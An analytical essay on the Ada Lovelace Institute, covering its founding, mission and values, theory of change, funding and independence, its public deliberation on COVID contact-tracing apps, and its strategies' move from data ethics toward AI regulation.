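# The Ada Lovelace Institute: mission, theory of change and strategies

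## Why was the Ada Lovelace Institute founded, and what does its mission mean?

The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set it up in 2018. The foundation committed £5 million over five years when it announced the institute early that year.

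The Ada Lovelace Institute had eight founding partners: the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the technology industry association techUK, and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that was then a programme of the Omidyar Network. The Institute is named after Ada Lovelace (1815–52), the mathematician who wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer. She held that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

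The Institute has described itself as a "research and deliberative body". "Deliberative" refers to public deliberation, in which members of the public hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. The Institute also publishes a theory of change, an account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the results it wants.

### The proposal of December 2017

The Nuffield Foundation made its plan for the Institute public in 2017, before the Institute had a name. In that year's budget, the British government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on AI. The Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) welcomed the Centre and promised to complement it with an independent "Convention" that would work "upstream of government and regulation". Tim Gardam, then the Foundation's chief executive, made the full case for the Convention at a techUK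 conference that December.

The subject was data ethics, the study of what is right or wrong in collecting and using data, including uses that the law permits. (The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, in a paper that the Oxford Internet Institute summarises, divide the field into the ethics of data, of algorithms and of professional practices.) As Gardam (2017), in *Social well-being and data ethics*, described the situation, new technology kept unsettling the meaning of words such as privacy, consent and ownership. Separate groups were holding separate conversations about the same questions. Hardly anyone had evidence on which parts of society gained from the data economy and which lost. The agenda was too wide for any one body, so Gardam divided it into three spheres:

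- **The regulator.** The Information Commissioner's Office already dealt with privacy and consent under data protection law. Britain had no AI regulation as such, meaning binding rules on AI with bodies that enforce them.
- **The government's adviser.** The new Centre would tell government, regulators and industry how they needed to respond.
- **The Convention.** A body independent of both would bring different interests together, look further ahead and build up evidence.

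Gardam argued that the Convention was needed alongside the two existing public bodies because both were arms of government, and arms of government neither could nor should cover everything. The government also wanted Britain to be a good place for technology companies, and it could not decide alone what counted as a public good.

Under the proposal, the Convention was to study uses of data and AI that were "not unlawful" but could do widespread harm or good, upset norms such as consent or professional expertise, lead to developments with unknown consequences, or give people different rights online and offline. The focus on lawful uses matters because a regulator or a court can already act on unlawful ones, but nobody is responsible for dealing with a harmful lawful use until somebody shows the damage and argues for a new rule.

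The founders' preferred example fits this less well than they seem to have thought. The Foundation's announcement pointed to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, but the Information Commissioner was already pursuing a search warrant in that case. Facial recognition is a better example. *Data science and the case for ethical responsibility*, a later speech (Gardam, 2019), describes how people had accepted security cameras for the sake of safety, and AI then made it possible to identify the people on camera and predict what they might do. Accepting the cameras hardly amounted to agreeing to those uses.

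Gardam also gave the Convention the goal of promoting "human flourishing", a phrase from a 2017 report by the Royal Society and the British Academy. Government lawyers had found the term hard to put into legislation. Gardam thought this was a good reason for an independent body to keep using it, because it went beyond aggregate benefit to include each person's sense of being an autonomous individual.

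The division of labour continued in the Institute's first months. In response to a government consultation, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) wrote that readily identifiable issues should mainly be the concern of government, regulators and practitioners, while the Institute would take on longer-term research and deliberation.

### What the founders took from bioethics

The Convention was modelled on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the Nuffield Foundation had established in 1991 and which examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. According to the minute that led to the Council, which Gardam quoted, the aim was to discuss moral problems before new techniques came into use, not after they had caused "public disquiet and anxiety". The Convention followed the Council in both this timing and its independence from government, which sets the Council apart from national bioethics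 bodies in other countries.

The proposed Convention also copied the Council's lack of formal powers, which Gardam said was part of the reason for the Council's influence. The Council had become a trusted forum where leading researchers opened up their thinking to people from other disciplines and from civil society. Gardam did not explain how a lack of powers helped, but a plausible reason is that scientists speak more freely about a doubtful project to a body that cannot punish anyone for it. Such openness mattered because the proposal placed the creators of technology at the centre of the debate. The Convention would have 12 to 15 members, serving as individuals rather than delegates, and a staff of about ten. Its working parties would produce advice, best practices and perhaps software. Nobody would have to follow its advice or use its work, and Gardam accepted that the body would have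 to prove its worth to those who might use its findings.

Gardam said the comparison between biomedicine and digital technology has limits. Ethics has always had a formal place in medicine. New biomedical techniques mostly come from universities and research industries that already scrutinise them, they take a long time to reach the public, and few people have the power to put them into practice. Digital technology involves far more actors, and an idea can reach the public almost immediately.

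These differences matter more than Gardam allowed. The Council can advise early because there is time for advice in medicine, and regulators, such as the authorities for embryo research and human tissue, can turn a good argument into a rule. By 2019 Gardam was complaining that Facebook, Google and Amazon faced "little effective regulatory framework". A forum without powers is in a much weaker position when no regulator has the power to act on its advice.

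The 2017 proposal was vague about the public's role, and Gardam said public engagement still needed thought. Imogen Parker, who led the Institute's development at the Foundation, soon made it the top priority. In her 2018 blog post *UK wants to lead the world in tech ethics*, she argued that companies cannot treat continued use of a service as approval of it, because people understand little of what happens to their data and designers build platforms to get their consent. Finding out what people think requires informing them and asking them.

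### What the mission claims

The Ada Lovelace Institute's founding prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, took its title from the Institute's mission. On its own, the phrase commits the Institute to very little, and probably any technology company would endorse it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our Strategy 2019–2020* defines a world where data and AI work for people and society as one in which their "opportunities, benefits and privileges" are "justly and equitably distributed and experienced". By this standard, a technology could make a country richer and healthier on average and still fail if the gains went to a few. The word "experienced" seems to add a further condition, since a service can be open to everyone and still work badly for some of the people who use it. The prospectus had already included the question "Whose values?" and a call to set out costs and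 benefits for different groups.

The mission statement is also about power. The Institute says that power is unequal in the legal and ethical debates over data-driven technology, and it promises to represent people in them. The public does not elect the Institute's board, so its authority to represent them is open to question. The prospectus asked how those with power to shape society could act "with public legitimacy". The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to the Institute, and its best answer is public deliberation.

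The Institute says it focuses on the types of societies people want to build, not the types of technologies. In later papers it calls its approach sociotechnical, which means treating a technology and the social setting in which it is used as one system, each shaping the other. For example, before asking whether a system for allocating school places is accurate, a researcher would ask what the allocation is for and whom it should help. The answer may be that the school system needs something other than software.

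The 2019–20 strategy gave the desired society four values:

- **Agency:** people should have the right, ability and power to decide for themselves about their lives, bodies and families, and data-driven technologies should not interfere where nobody wants them to.
- **Solidarity:** data and AI should make societies better and communities stronger, and should improve life for vulnerable groups.
- **Equity:** the benefits should go to everyone and not collect in the hands of a powerful few.
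- **Diversity:** data and AI should account for differences of identity, make room for debate between cultures, and give individuals a say in the institutions that govern their lives.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2021–24* (2021) and *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) both keep the mission and the sentence about just and equitable distribution, but they replace the four values listed in 2019–20 with six working principles, such as independence and rigour. Because these principles describe how a good research institute behaves rather than what a good society is like, the 2019–20 list remains the fullest account of what the mission is supposed to mean.

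### A test case: AI note-taking in social work

The Institute's recent study *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) provides a case for testing these values. British councils are buying AI tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations, and one such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The tools are attractive because social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they help. Most social workers in the study were enthusiastic, but they also told the researchers about serious errors they had caught, including false reports of suicidal thoughts.

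Such errors may affect some groups more than others. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, classified more than 3,000 mistakes that a leading commercial speech recognition system made with recordings of speakers from the north-east of England, whose dialect is known to give such systems trouble. Summaries can also be skewed. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), Google's model Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. Neither finding shows that a given council's tool fails a given group. But suppose a council's tool saves time on most cases while garbling the records of people with a strong local dialect.

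Under the four values, time saved on average cannot justify the tool, because equity concerns who gets the benefit. Solidarity means considering the people in the records, who are often vulnerable, and diversity means the council must check how the tool handles different kinds of speech. Agency suggests that a family should be able to refuse the tool or correct the record. At present, some social workers choose not to use it with certain families, but that is at the worker's discretion. The Institute interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils, and *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports its finding that councils have mostly put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people when assessing the tools.

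What the values do not settle is whether the council should switch the tool off. Some invented numbers help. Say that a social worker's own notes contain ten errors per case for everybody, and that the tool cuts this to two for nine people in ten. For the remaining tenth, the dialect speakers, consider two possibilities:

| Errors per case for dialect speakers | Average over everyone | Lowest average | Best for the worst-off | Most equal |
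|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | Use the tool | Use the tool | Keep the old notes |
| 12 | 3.0 | Use the tool | Keep the old notes | Keep the old notes |

The last three columns are rival theories of fairness set out in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a report the Nuffield Foundation commissioned partly to inform the Institute's work. The phrase "equitably distributed" does not specify which theory applies. Councils also don't know which row they are in. Parker grants that the tools, used responsibly, may match or improve on an overstretched social worker's notes, but independent and systematic comparisons are lacking.

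The values can also conflict. Letting families opt out protects their agency, but those who do may get less of their social worker's attention, which is bad for equity. Withdrawing the tool protects dialect speakers but leaves social workers less time for other vulnerable people, so solidarity is a reason both for and against withdrawing it. The strategy doesn't rank the four values or give a rule for trading one against another.

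Whittlestone and colleagues separate true dilemmas, where one value must give way, from dilemmas in practice, which better technology or more time could remove. The dialect problem looks like the practical kind, since more recordings of local speech might fix it, and the council then has to decide whether to wait. For true dilemmas, they warn against relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because values are vague and the numbers can hide contested judgements. They recommend inclusive public deliberation, aimed at trade-offs that respect the rights of those affected. This fits the Institute well, but it also means that a procedure must settle the hardest part of what the mission means. A panel drawn from the whole city could still outvote the dialect speakers unless somebody has fixed beforehand which rights are not up for a vote.

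The Institute has come close to conceding that its mission lacks a clear definition. In its 2025–28 strategy, it writes that phrases such as "public benefit" and "public interest" AI "lack specificity, legitimacy and a clear vision", and that technology companies have exploited such language to justify what they do. The Institute is criticising other people's language, but its own phrase, "work for people and society", is not obviously more specific. The first of its new objectives, set seven years after its founding, is to explore what "AI in the public interest" could mean. The Institute plans to ask different communities about different uses of AI, including where their "red lines" lie, which suggests that it does not expect to find a single definition.

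## How does the Institute say its work brings change?

The Ada Lovelace Institute has no formal powers, so its work brings change only if it leads people who have such powers, or people who can put pressure on them, to act differently. Each of the Institute's three strategies includes an account of how it expects this to happen.

### The chain in 2019–20

In its first strategy, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the systems governing data and AI needed fundamental change, which could come from four sources. Researchers and scientists set the research agenda. Companies choose their business models and their partners. Tech workers can act collectively, and consumers can choose other products. Governments at every level can regulate and offer incentives. The Institute hoped to influence all four, and its plan comes down to a chain with five links:

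1. The Institute does research, runs working groups and expert meetings, and brings members of the public together to discuss a technology.
2. This produces reports, toolkits, guidance and a record of what the public thinks.
3. Experts, companies, policymakers, civil society organisations and the wider public read these outputs or help to make them.
4. Some of those people act. Companies adopt better practices, policymakers write new rules or enforce old ones in new ways, and people who feel better informed demand change as voters or customers.
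5. Data and AI come to work for people and society.

The Institute grouped the results it wanted into three outcomes: evidence building; changed practices, policies and laws; and an informed public dialogue. Evidence building is an odd one to call an outcome, because it is mostly something the Institute does. A good report goes a long way towards achieving it even if nobody acts on the report. (The Institute did add that people should try out and evaluate the solutions it helped to devise, which needs somebody else's cooperation.)

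The fourth link in the chain is the least explained. The Institute listed influence on policymakers as a result without explaining what would influence them. It implied that evidence would, since it wrote that evidence was lacking and that it would fill this gap.

### What changed in 2021 and 2025

For 2021–24, the Ada Lovelace Institute reduced its activities to three (building evidence, convening diverse voices, and shaping policy and practice) and linked each to three results with the words "so that". It convenes people so that, for instance, civil society organisations gain new knowledge and campaign for change. It works on policy so that regulators create and enforce new rules and have the capacity to use new tools. With this format, the Institute has to state what each activity is for, but not why the activity should produce the result.

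In the earlier version, one route to change was voters or customers demanding it, but none of the nine "so that" statements includes this. Instead, the Institute finds out how people, especially the most marginalised, experience data and AI, and takes this to those in charge. That is a more believable role for an organisation that then had an executive team of 16, but much depends on whether those in charge listen.

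The Institute also said it had learned that "earlier is better", and that it would concentrate on policies still in development and technologies still in design. This seems right, since an official can change a plan without embarrassment before announcing it. But there is less evidence about what a technology does in its early stages, and evidence is the main thing the Institute has to offer.

The same strategy names five areas in which the Institute looks for its effects:

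- policy and law, as when its evidence makes a new law possible
- practice, such as a company's decision to change a product
- capacity building, for example when a regulator's staff gain new skills
- understanding and awareness of issues that had received little attention
- attitudes and perceptions, including a new appreciation of other people's views

The five areas are not steps in a sequence. If a regulator's staff learned a lot from a briefing but regulated exactly as before, the Institute could still count an effect in at least one area.

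The 2025–28 strategy keeps the five areas with small changes ("capacity building" becomes "capability and preparedness") and calls the whole account a theory of impact. The Ada Lovelace Institute now describes its approach as "relational and realistic", meaning that it belongs to a network of people and organisations and its work contributes to change alongside theirs. It had already written of its "contribution" in 2021. Its parent, the Nuffield Foundation, takes the same view in its *Annual report and financial statements 2024*, which says that impact takes time, may be indirect and always involves working with others.

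In the newer part, the Institute says it is most effective when it spots trends early, brings different people together, clarifies technical debates, informs those who design and govern technology about public attitudes, widens the range of people who contribute to governance, and fills gaps in the evidence about technology in its social setting. All six conditions describe the Institute's own conduct rather than outside circumstances, such as whether a bill is before Parliament or whether a minister has already committed to an opposing policy. Staff could use the list to plan their work, but it would be of little help in predicting when that work will succeed.

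### Independence and trust

The Institute calls independence its "defining quality", as its founders intended. The reasoning seems to be that companies, officials and campaigners will all listen to a body that isn't paid by any of them. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute said that it accepted no private-sector funding and did no consultancy or contract work for companies, in order to guard against the perception of influence. That makes sense, because trust depends on perceived as well as actual influence. The 2025–28 strategy doesn't repeat the ban, though it still promises independence from government and industry.

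The ban covers companies but not public bodies, although the Ada Lovelace Institute also claims independence from government on its *Our funders* page. Funders up to 2021 included the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, and the NHS AI Lab. The Lab supported research on impact assessment that was meant to inform its work with AI developers.

The Nuffield Foundation provides most of the Institute's money. According to the Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2025* (2026), the Institute spent £2.87 million in 2025. About 76% of this came from the Foundation's unrestricted funds, and the rest came from restricted funds, which donors had given for particular purposes. In 2024, the Institute spent £3.23 million, exactly half from each source. The Foundation put in a third more in 2025, while spending from restricted funds fell by more than half.

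The Foundation also lists the Institute in its accounts as an "in-house programme" and expects its centres to work within the framework of its strategic review. It appoints members of the Institute's Oversight Board, as the University of Edinburgh mentioned when the philosopher Shannon Vallor joined.

None of this is interference. As an endowed charity, the Foundation has no commercial or electoral interests, and its money is probably safer than a grant from a ministry that the Institute might want to criticise. Still, if the Foundation lost interest in AI, the Institute would lose about three-quarters of its budget.

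The industry association techUK was one of the Institute's founding partners. The board listed in the Institute's first strategy also included an adviser to an executive at the consultancy Accenture and a chief superintendent of West Midlands Police, at a time when the Institute was studying facial recognition. Being a founding partner does not by itself give techUK control, and companies are more likely to join a discussion if their own association helped set up the host. But a campaigner who distrusts the industry could reasonably distrust the Institute because of techUK's role.

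Even if everyone trusted the Institute, that would not be enough to bring change. A minister could believe its report but do nothing about it, and still follow the advice of a less trusted company because the minister needs that company more.

### Public voice and legitimacy

The Institute argues for public deliberation on the grounds that people have more reason to accept a decision about technology if members of the public, given time and evidence, have helped to shape it. This works only if the wider public accepts the judgement of the few dozen people who took part, and the decision-maker takes that judgement seriously.

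The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021–24 strategy has five objectives for public engagement: settle the purpose before the method, amplify the voices of people whom the debate leaves out, innovate, build partnerships, and avoid "instrumentalising" the public. To meet the last objective and secure decision-makers' attention, the Institute said it would partner only with those who show that they are committed to public engagement and "will listen and respond to outcomes". This rule protects participants from spending time on questions a ministry has already settled, but it also steers the Institute towards the officials who need the least persuading. Officials who are hostile to public involvement don't qualify as partners, and good results with officials who are already keen are weak evidence that deliberation can change anybody's mind.

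By 2025 the Institute was stating outright that new forms of participation "require institutional backing and political buy-in to succeed". As theory, this may be the most useful sentence in the three strategies, because it identifies a condition outside the Institute's control and implies a prediction that deliberation without a backer will not change decisions. It is also awkward for the Institute, which can't supply that backing itself.

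The Institute says less about people who don't take part. Nobody elected the participants, and most citizens will never hear of them. One possible reason to accept their conclusions is that they resemble the population, so other people would have concluded the same with the same time and evidence. But that argument requires a representative sample, whereas amplifying marginalised voices means deliberately over-representing some groups. The strategy leaves the choice between the two to each project.

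### Evidence and incentives

Good evidence should help policymakers make better decisions if the problem in 2019 was a shortage of evidence, but they may know what the evidence shows and have reasons to ignore it. A government that has promised growth and wants to attract AI investment gains little from a report in favour of stricter rules, even if the report is right.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025–28 strategy describes governments that see AI as a way out of economic stagnation and believe they are in an "arms race". These governments are reopening agreed protections in exchange for uncertain but heavily marketed benefits. The Institute responds with Objective 3, which concerns incentives for managing AI risks. It plans to study investors, buyers of AI and the firms that check AI systems, since they may have commercial reasons to want risks controlled. It will also try to show policymakers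 the social, economic and political damage of leaving risks unmanaged, including the loss of public trust.

This changes the theory quite a lot, because evidence now has to show people that they are mistaken about their own interests, and sometimes they aren't. Suppose a minister backs a new data centre, expecting its jobs before the next election and the harms of badly governed AI ten years after it. An accurate account of the harms would only confirm that choice. Pressure from voters might change it, but the Institute included that route in its 2019–20 theory and left it out of the 2021 statements. Its plan to convene trade unions and consumer groups, under Objective 4, might partly restore that route.

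### The contact-tracing app

In spring 2020 the British government was building a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in *Why the government must engage the public on its COVID-19 response* that, as far as public information showed, the public had played no part in the app's initial development. That May, the Institute and three partners (the social research firm Traverse, the participation organisation Involve, and Bang the Table, which runs online consultations) asked 28 members of the public when they would consider such technologies appropriate.

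In *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* (2020), Traverse, the Ada Lovelace Institute and their partners report that they recruited participants through community groups in Camden and Kent, offered each person £120, and could include only people who were already online. The participants spent just over nine hours in seven video workshops, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020). They questioned several specialists, including the Institute's own director, Carly Kind.

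The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) sets out four "steers" from the group:

- publish clear evidence on whether the technology works
- bring in independent people to assess it
- set limits on what data anyone holds, for what purpose and for how long
- deal from the start with the needs of vulnerable groups and the risks to them

One participant worried about neighbours in shared housing who had to go out to work and could not stay at home for two weeks. Others feared that immunity certificates would become a "gateway to privileges". Many thought the app should be voluntary but that people had a strong responsibility to use it.

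Ordinary interviews had produced a narrower discussion. For *COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, Samuel, Roberts and colleagues (2021) interviewed 35 people in April 2020. Many had barely heard of such apps, some imagined being watched wherever they went, and they talked mainly about privacy and surveillance. The 28 participants in the deliberation went on to discuss testing, housing and financial support for people who had to isolate. Deliberation may well explain the difference, but both groups were small and were questioned about a month apart in a fast-moving crisis.

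The participants made no formal recommendations, because the organisers thought it inappropriate to seek them when no public body had commissioned the exercise. The Institute then wrote its own ten-point checklist for government and developers, drawing on the deliberation and on other research. In it, the Institute called for an ethics board, which participants had wanted, and a "Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies", which it had already proposed in an earlier report. A minister reading the checklist would have had trouble telling which ideas came from the public and which from the Institute.

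Working without the government let the organisers be completely open with participants, which they believed would have been impossible if they had seen confidential information. The disadvantage was that official information came too slowly, and the government had not published the results of the app's trial on the Isle of Wight. Of the 24 people who answered both the opening and closing surveys, 9 felt poorly informed about the app at the start and 13 at the end. The organisers thought this was partly because the more people learned, the more they realised that nobody could answer their questions, which is the drawback of intervening early.

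The two reports on the deliberation document the activity and its output, but no effect on the app. The Institute published its findings in August 2020, a good time to influence the app because the government was starting to pilot a second version. But the government had already made its biggest design decision in June, when it replaced its centralised system with one built on Google and Apple's software. The Institute's report mentions that the switch solved technical problems, such as detecting iPhones, but doesn't connect it to the deliberation. Neither report traces any feature of the app to the 28 participants, which would have been hard to do because both came out before the national launch. In its 2025–28 strategy, the Institute says it has shaped the adoption and design of contact-tracing apps. That may be true of its other pandemic work, but the reports on this deliberation don't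 show it.

There is better evidence that the method spread. Two of the project's four aims were about online deliberation itself, and Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Trialling rapid online deliberation to inform public policy* presents the project as a case study. Under the Institute's later classification, this would count as an effect on practice, though not on the technology participants discussed.

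### Could the theory turn out to be wrong?

Theories of change are common among charities and development agencies, and evaluators disagree about their worth. Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) defend them in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*, but accept that they may have fallen short in practice because people misunderstand them, misuse them or are too unimaginative about what they could be. The evaluation organisation 3ie sets a demanding standard, under which a theory must rest on evidence gathered over time and make predictions. A chart of intended results with some assumptions added does not qualify. At a minimum, the assumptions should be explicit.

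The Institute states some of its assumptions, such as the value of early intervention and the need for political backing. It doesn't state two others that its theory of change depends on: that policymakers will act on evidence they trust, and that the wider public will accept the judgement of a small group. BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, asks for explicit "change theories" as well as "action theories", roughly why people change and what an organisation does to bring that about. The Institute has plenty of action theories. Cieslik and Leeuwis (2021), in *Theorising theories of change in international development*, examine how such documents relate to what social scientists think about change, a link they say researchers had neglected. The Institute's three strategies don't make that link either, and none draws on the decades of political science research into why governments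 take up some issues and drop others.

The earliest version of the Ada Lovelace Institute's theory of change is the easiest to test. In 2019–20 the Institute promised surveys, independent evaluations of pilot projects, an annual impact report, and openness about work that had no measurable or positive effect. The 2021–24 strategy lists signs of success under each goal, for example that public deliberation becomes an accepted part of making policy on data and AI. This could fail to happen, but the Institute gave no date or starting point, and if it did happen, it would still be unclear who deserved the credit. The Institute also wrote that it would build evidence "to demonstrate" that its activities were leading to the intended outcomes, but evidence gathered for that purpose is less likely to show that they are not. The 2025–28 strategy repeats the promise to share failures openly but lists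 no signs of success.

There is a case for keeping a theory of change loose, because an institute that claimed to know exactly how its reports would change the law would deserve less trust. *Hang on, do we know what a Theory of Change approach actually is?*, from the development think tank ODI, compares pursuing change to travelling by sailboat rather than by train, and recommends modesty about what can be achieved. But a modest theory can still be tested. Jeni Tennison's *Theory of Change* for Connected by Data, which helps communities influence how organisations use data, describes its contents as "current working assumptions" and promises to test them.

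The Institute could test claims it already makes. If recommendations have more influence when they come earlier, governments should adopt a larger share of those they receive before publishing a proposal than of those they receive afterwards. If public participation needs a committed decision-maker to be effective, deliberations that have one should change more decisions than those that don't, and the contact-tracing exercise would be one case in the second group. The comparison would be rough, because officials may prefer to back deliberation on easier questions, but it would give the Institute a way to find out if it was wrong.

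## How did its strategies move from data ethics towards AI regulation?

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out its plans in a 2018 prospectus and in strategies for 2019–20, 2021–24 and 2025–28. Its focus shifted partly from ethics to regulation between the prospectus and the 2021–24 strategy, although it had regulation in view from the beginning. Regulation is less prominent in the newest strategy than it was in 2021.

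| | Stated aims | Main programmes | Ethics | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 prospectus | Build evidence, convene diverse voices, define and inform good practice | None yet, only "use cases" in areas such as housing, health and work | The main subject | One of six areas of focus |
| 2019–20 | Establish the conditions for data and AI to work for people, deal with harmful cases, understand future consequences | Rethinking Data, the algorithmic state, biometrics, health data, sustainable AI | A research network, JUST AI | One of four sources of change |
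| 2021–24 | Six goals, from inequality to scholarship | Biometrics, public-sector algorithms, the future of regulation, health data and COVID-19, ethics and accountability in practice | A field to build, and practices to examine | A programme of its own |
| 2025–28 | Four objectives: the public interest, public services, incentives, power | None listed separately from the objectives | One mention, in an older aim | One of several ways to manage risk |

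### The wording of the third aim

The Ada Lovelace Institute's three core aims in its prospectus were to build evidence, bring different people together, and "define and inform good practice" in the design and deployment of data and AI. Only the third has changed much. In 2021 the Institute wrote of shaping and informing "good policy and practice", and in 2025 of "influencing policy and practice". The 2019–20 strategy has no exact counterpart to this aim, though in it the Institute called itself "policy and practice facing".

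Professional bodies define good practice by setting a standard that practitioners can choose whether to follow. Adding "policy" to the aim brings in people who can require practitioners to follow it. Dropping "define" also made the aim more modest, since defining good practice was a big claim for an organisation without powers. Dropping "good" in 2025 probably means little, because the Institute still promises in the same sentence to prioritise societal benefits.

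The Institute has always included ethics in its aim of bringing people together. In 2018 it wanted a "shared understanding of the ethical issues", and since 2021 it has wanted an "inclusive" one.

### The ethics agenda of 2018–19

The prospectus has a section headed "impacts and ethics", and the contact mailbox was called "dataethics". The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of ethical challenges covered unreliable data, privacy, consent, bias, opaque decisions by machine learning systems and covert political messaging. The Institute planned working groups around ethical "test cases" and asked whether society could set rules by agreeing on principles or would have to think through trade-offs instead.

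The prospectus covered law as well as ethics, and listed "regulation and the law" among its areas of focus. The Institute wanted to explore "the networks of control and influence" around data. One of the prospectus's five closing questions was what rights and protections citizens should have and how to make them real, which seems hard to answer without discussing law.

In the Nuffield Foundation's 2019 research roadmap, Whittlestone and colleagues set out a sequence from ethics to regulation. They reviewed more than 100 academic papers and held three workshops. They found wide agreement on values such as fairness, but also three gaps: people used key terms to mean different things, paid too little attention to conflicts between values, and lacked evidence about both the technology and different public groups' views of it.

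The roadmap concentrates on four such conflicts:

- accurate predictions against fair and equal treatment
- personalised services against solidarity and citizenship
- better public services against privacy and control over personal information
- convenience through automation against dignity and self-actualisation

Whittlestone and colleagues focused on what researchers should do and mostly left aside what governments should do. Even so, they wrote in their summary that the purpose of this knowledge was to improve standards, regulations and systems of oversight. Such knowledge is useful because a legislator who wants to ban unfair algorithms has to know which kind of unfairness to ban. But philosophers can go on clarifying "fairness" indefinitely, and at some point a government has to legislate with whatever definition it has.

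### Data, biometrics and the state in 2019–20

Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer, became the Institute's first director in July 2019, after its prospectus and before its first strategy. In *Season's greetings*, Kind (2020) remembered feeling like a nervous *Masterchef* contestant who had excellent ingredients but still had to write the recipe.

The resulting strategy was much more explicit about law. The Ada Lovelace Institute named government regulation as one of its four sources of change, and new rules as one of the results it wanted. Its central programme, Rethinking Data, was mostly about how societies govern data.

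The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Rethinking Data* (2020) explains why existing law was not enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights over their personal data, but people had few effective ways to enforce those rights. Users who consent to a platform's terms have little real choice if refusing would exclude them from social and working life. Rules written for individuals rarely protect the privacy of groups. Competition law was also hard to apply to services that people get in exchange for data instead of money.

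The programme had three strands. In the first, the Institute would study how the British media and policymakers talk about data, and work with members of the public to develop other ways of describing it. The second covered practices for sharing data, such as data trusts and co-operatives. In the third, the Institute would look for gaps in British and EU law, examine how people could get redress, and recommend reforms that built on the GDPR. The economist Diane Coyle and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, chaired the working group on regulation. The Institute wrote that top-down regulation "might be necessary, but it is far from sufficient".

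The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that stronger rules were necessary because "ethically indefensible uses of data" were spreading, and took its examples (total surveillance, addictive designs, the exploitation of vulnerable people) from a report by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. An organisation that argues for regulation on ethical grounds like these can do more and more legal work without abandoning ethics.

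In its algorithmic state programme, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined how data and AI were changing people's dealings with government, especially for vulnerable groups. It also wanted to describe a state that used data well.

The biometrics programme dealt with technologies that identify or classify people by physical characteristics, such as their faces. Its two main parts were a Citizens' Biometrics Council, to discuss what the public found acceptable, and an independent review of the law, to be led by the barrister Matthew Ryder. The Council, which ended up with 50 members, considered the question "What is and isn't okay when it comes to biometrics?"

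By 2022 the Institute had moved from that question to a fairly detailed proposal for legislation. *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, its submission to a United Nations consultation, summarises the proposal. Parliament would pass a law covering both public and private users. A new independent regulator would check that each technology was accurate and, for more sensitive uses, proportionate to its purpose. Until then there would be a moratorium on picking people out of a crowd in public places, and on many uses that sort people into categories. This is the clearest move from ethics to regulation in the Institute's work, and it happened within a single programme that had planned for both the public discussion and the legal review from the start.

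### Impatience with principles

The Institute also helped set up JUST AI, a network of ethics researchers, with the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The announcement on an LSE blog criticised high-level ethical principles for squeezing out questions of justice.

Kind made the same complaint at more length in a 2020 VentureBeat essay, *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something*. The Institute had just hosted an event called "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels". Kind counted 74 sets of AI principles published between 2016 and 2019 and called them the first wave of ethical AI. Philosophers dominated this wave, which favoured ethics over law, and critics accused technology companies of using it to avoid regulation. In the second wave, computer scientists tried to make algorithms fairer by technical means. Kind welcomed a third wave, concerned with power and justice,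 whose methods included audits, lawsuits, protests and bans.

It would be a mistake to read the essay as a rejection of ethics. Kind's objection to the second wave was that it asked whether a system worked and left no room to ask whether it should, which is an ethical question if anything is. What Kind rejected was ethics as a substitute for enforceable rules. The essay dismissed the ethics board for the government's contact-tracing app as weak, and said that its failure had finished off "toothless ethical figureheads". (The Institute's own checklist for the app, published the same month, still asked for an ethics board, presumably a stronger one.)

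### Six goals and a European law, 2021–24

For 2021–24, the Ada Lovelace Institute set itself six goals:

1. Interrogate inequalities caused by data and AI.
2. Rebalance power over data and AI, through audits, impact assessments, oversight bodies and law.
3. Amplify the voices of people in debates and policy.
4. Promote sustainable data stewardship, meaning responsible and trustworthy handling of data.
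5. Anticipate transformative innovations before they reach mainstream debate.
6. Create space for diverse scholarship.

Regulation matters most to the second goal. Its signs of success included British rules that provided for auditing and independent oversight, and AI laws in Britain and abroad with accountability mechanisms "in line with Ada's research". These aims are much more specific than informing good practice.

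Regulation also had its own programme for the first time, "The future of regulation", which incorporated the Rethinking Data working group and added a plan to inform the EU's AI law. The Institute described this law as the first comprehensive regulatory framework for AI. In March 2022 it published the scholar Lilian Edwards's legal opinion on the draft law. According to the Institute's later summary, the opinion discussed assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone used it. Assessors would have to ask whether the system was needed, consult the people it might affect and publish the results.

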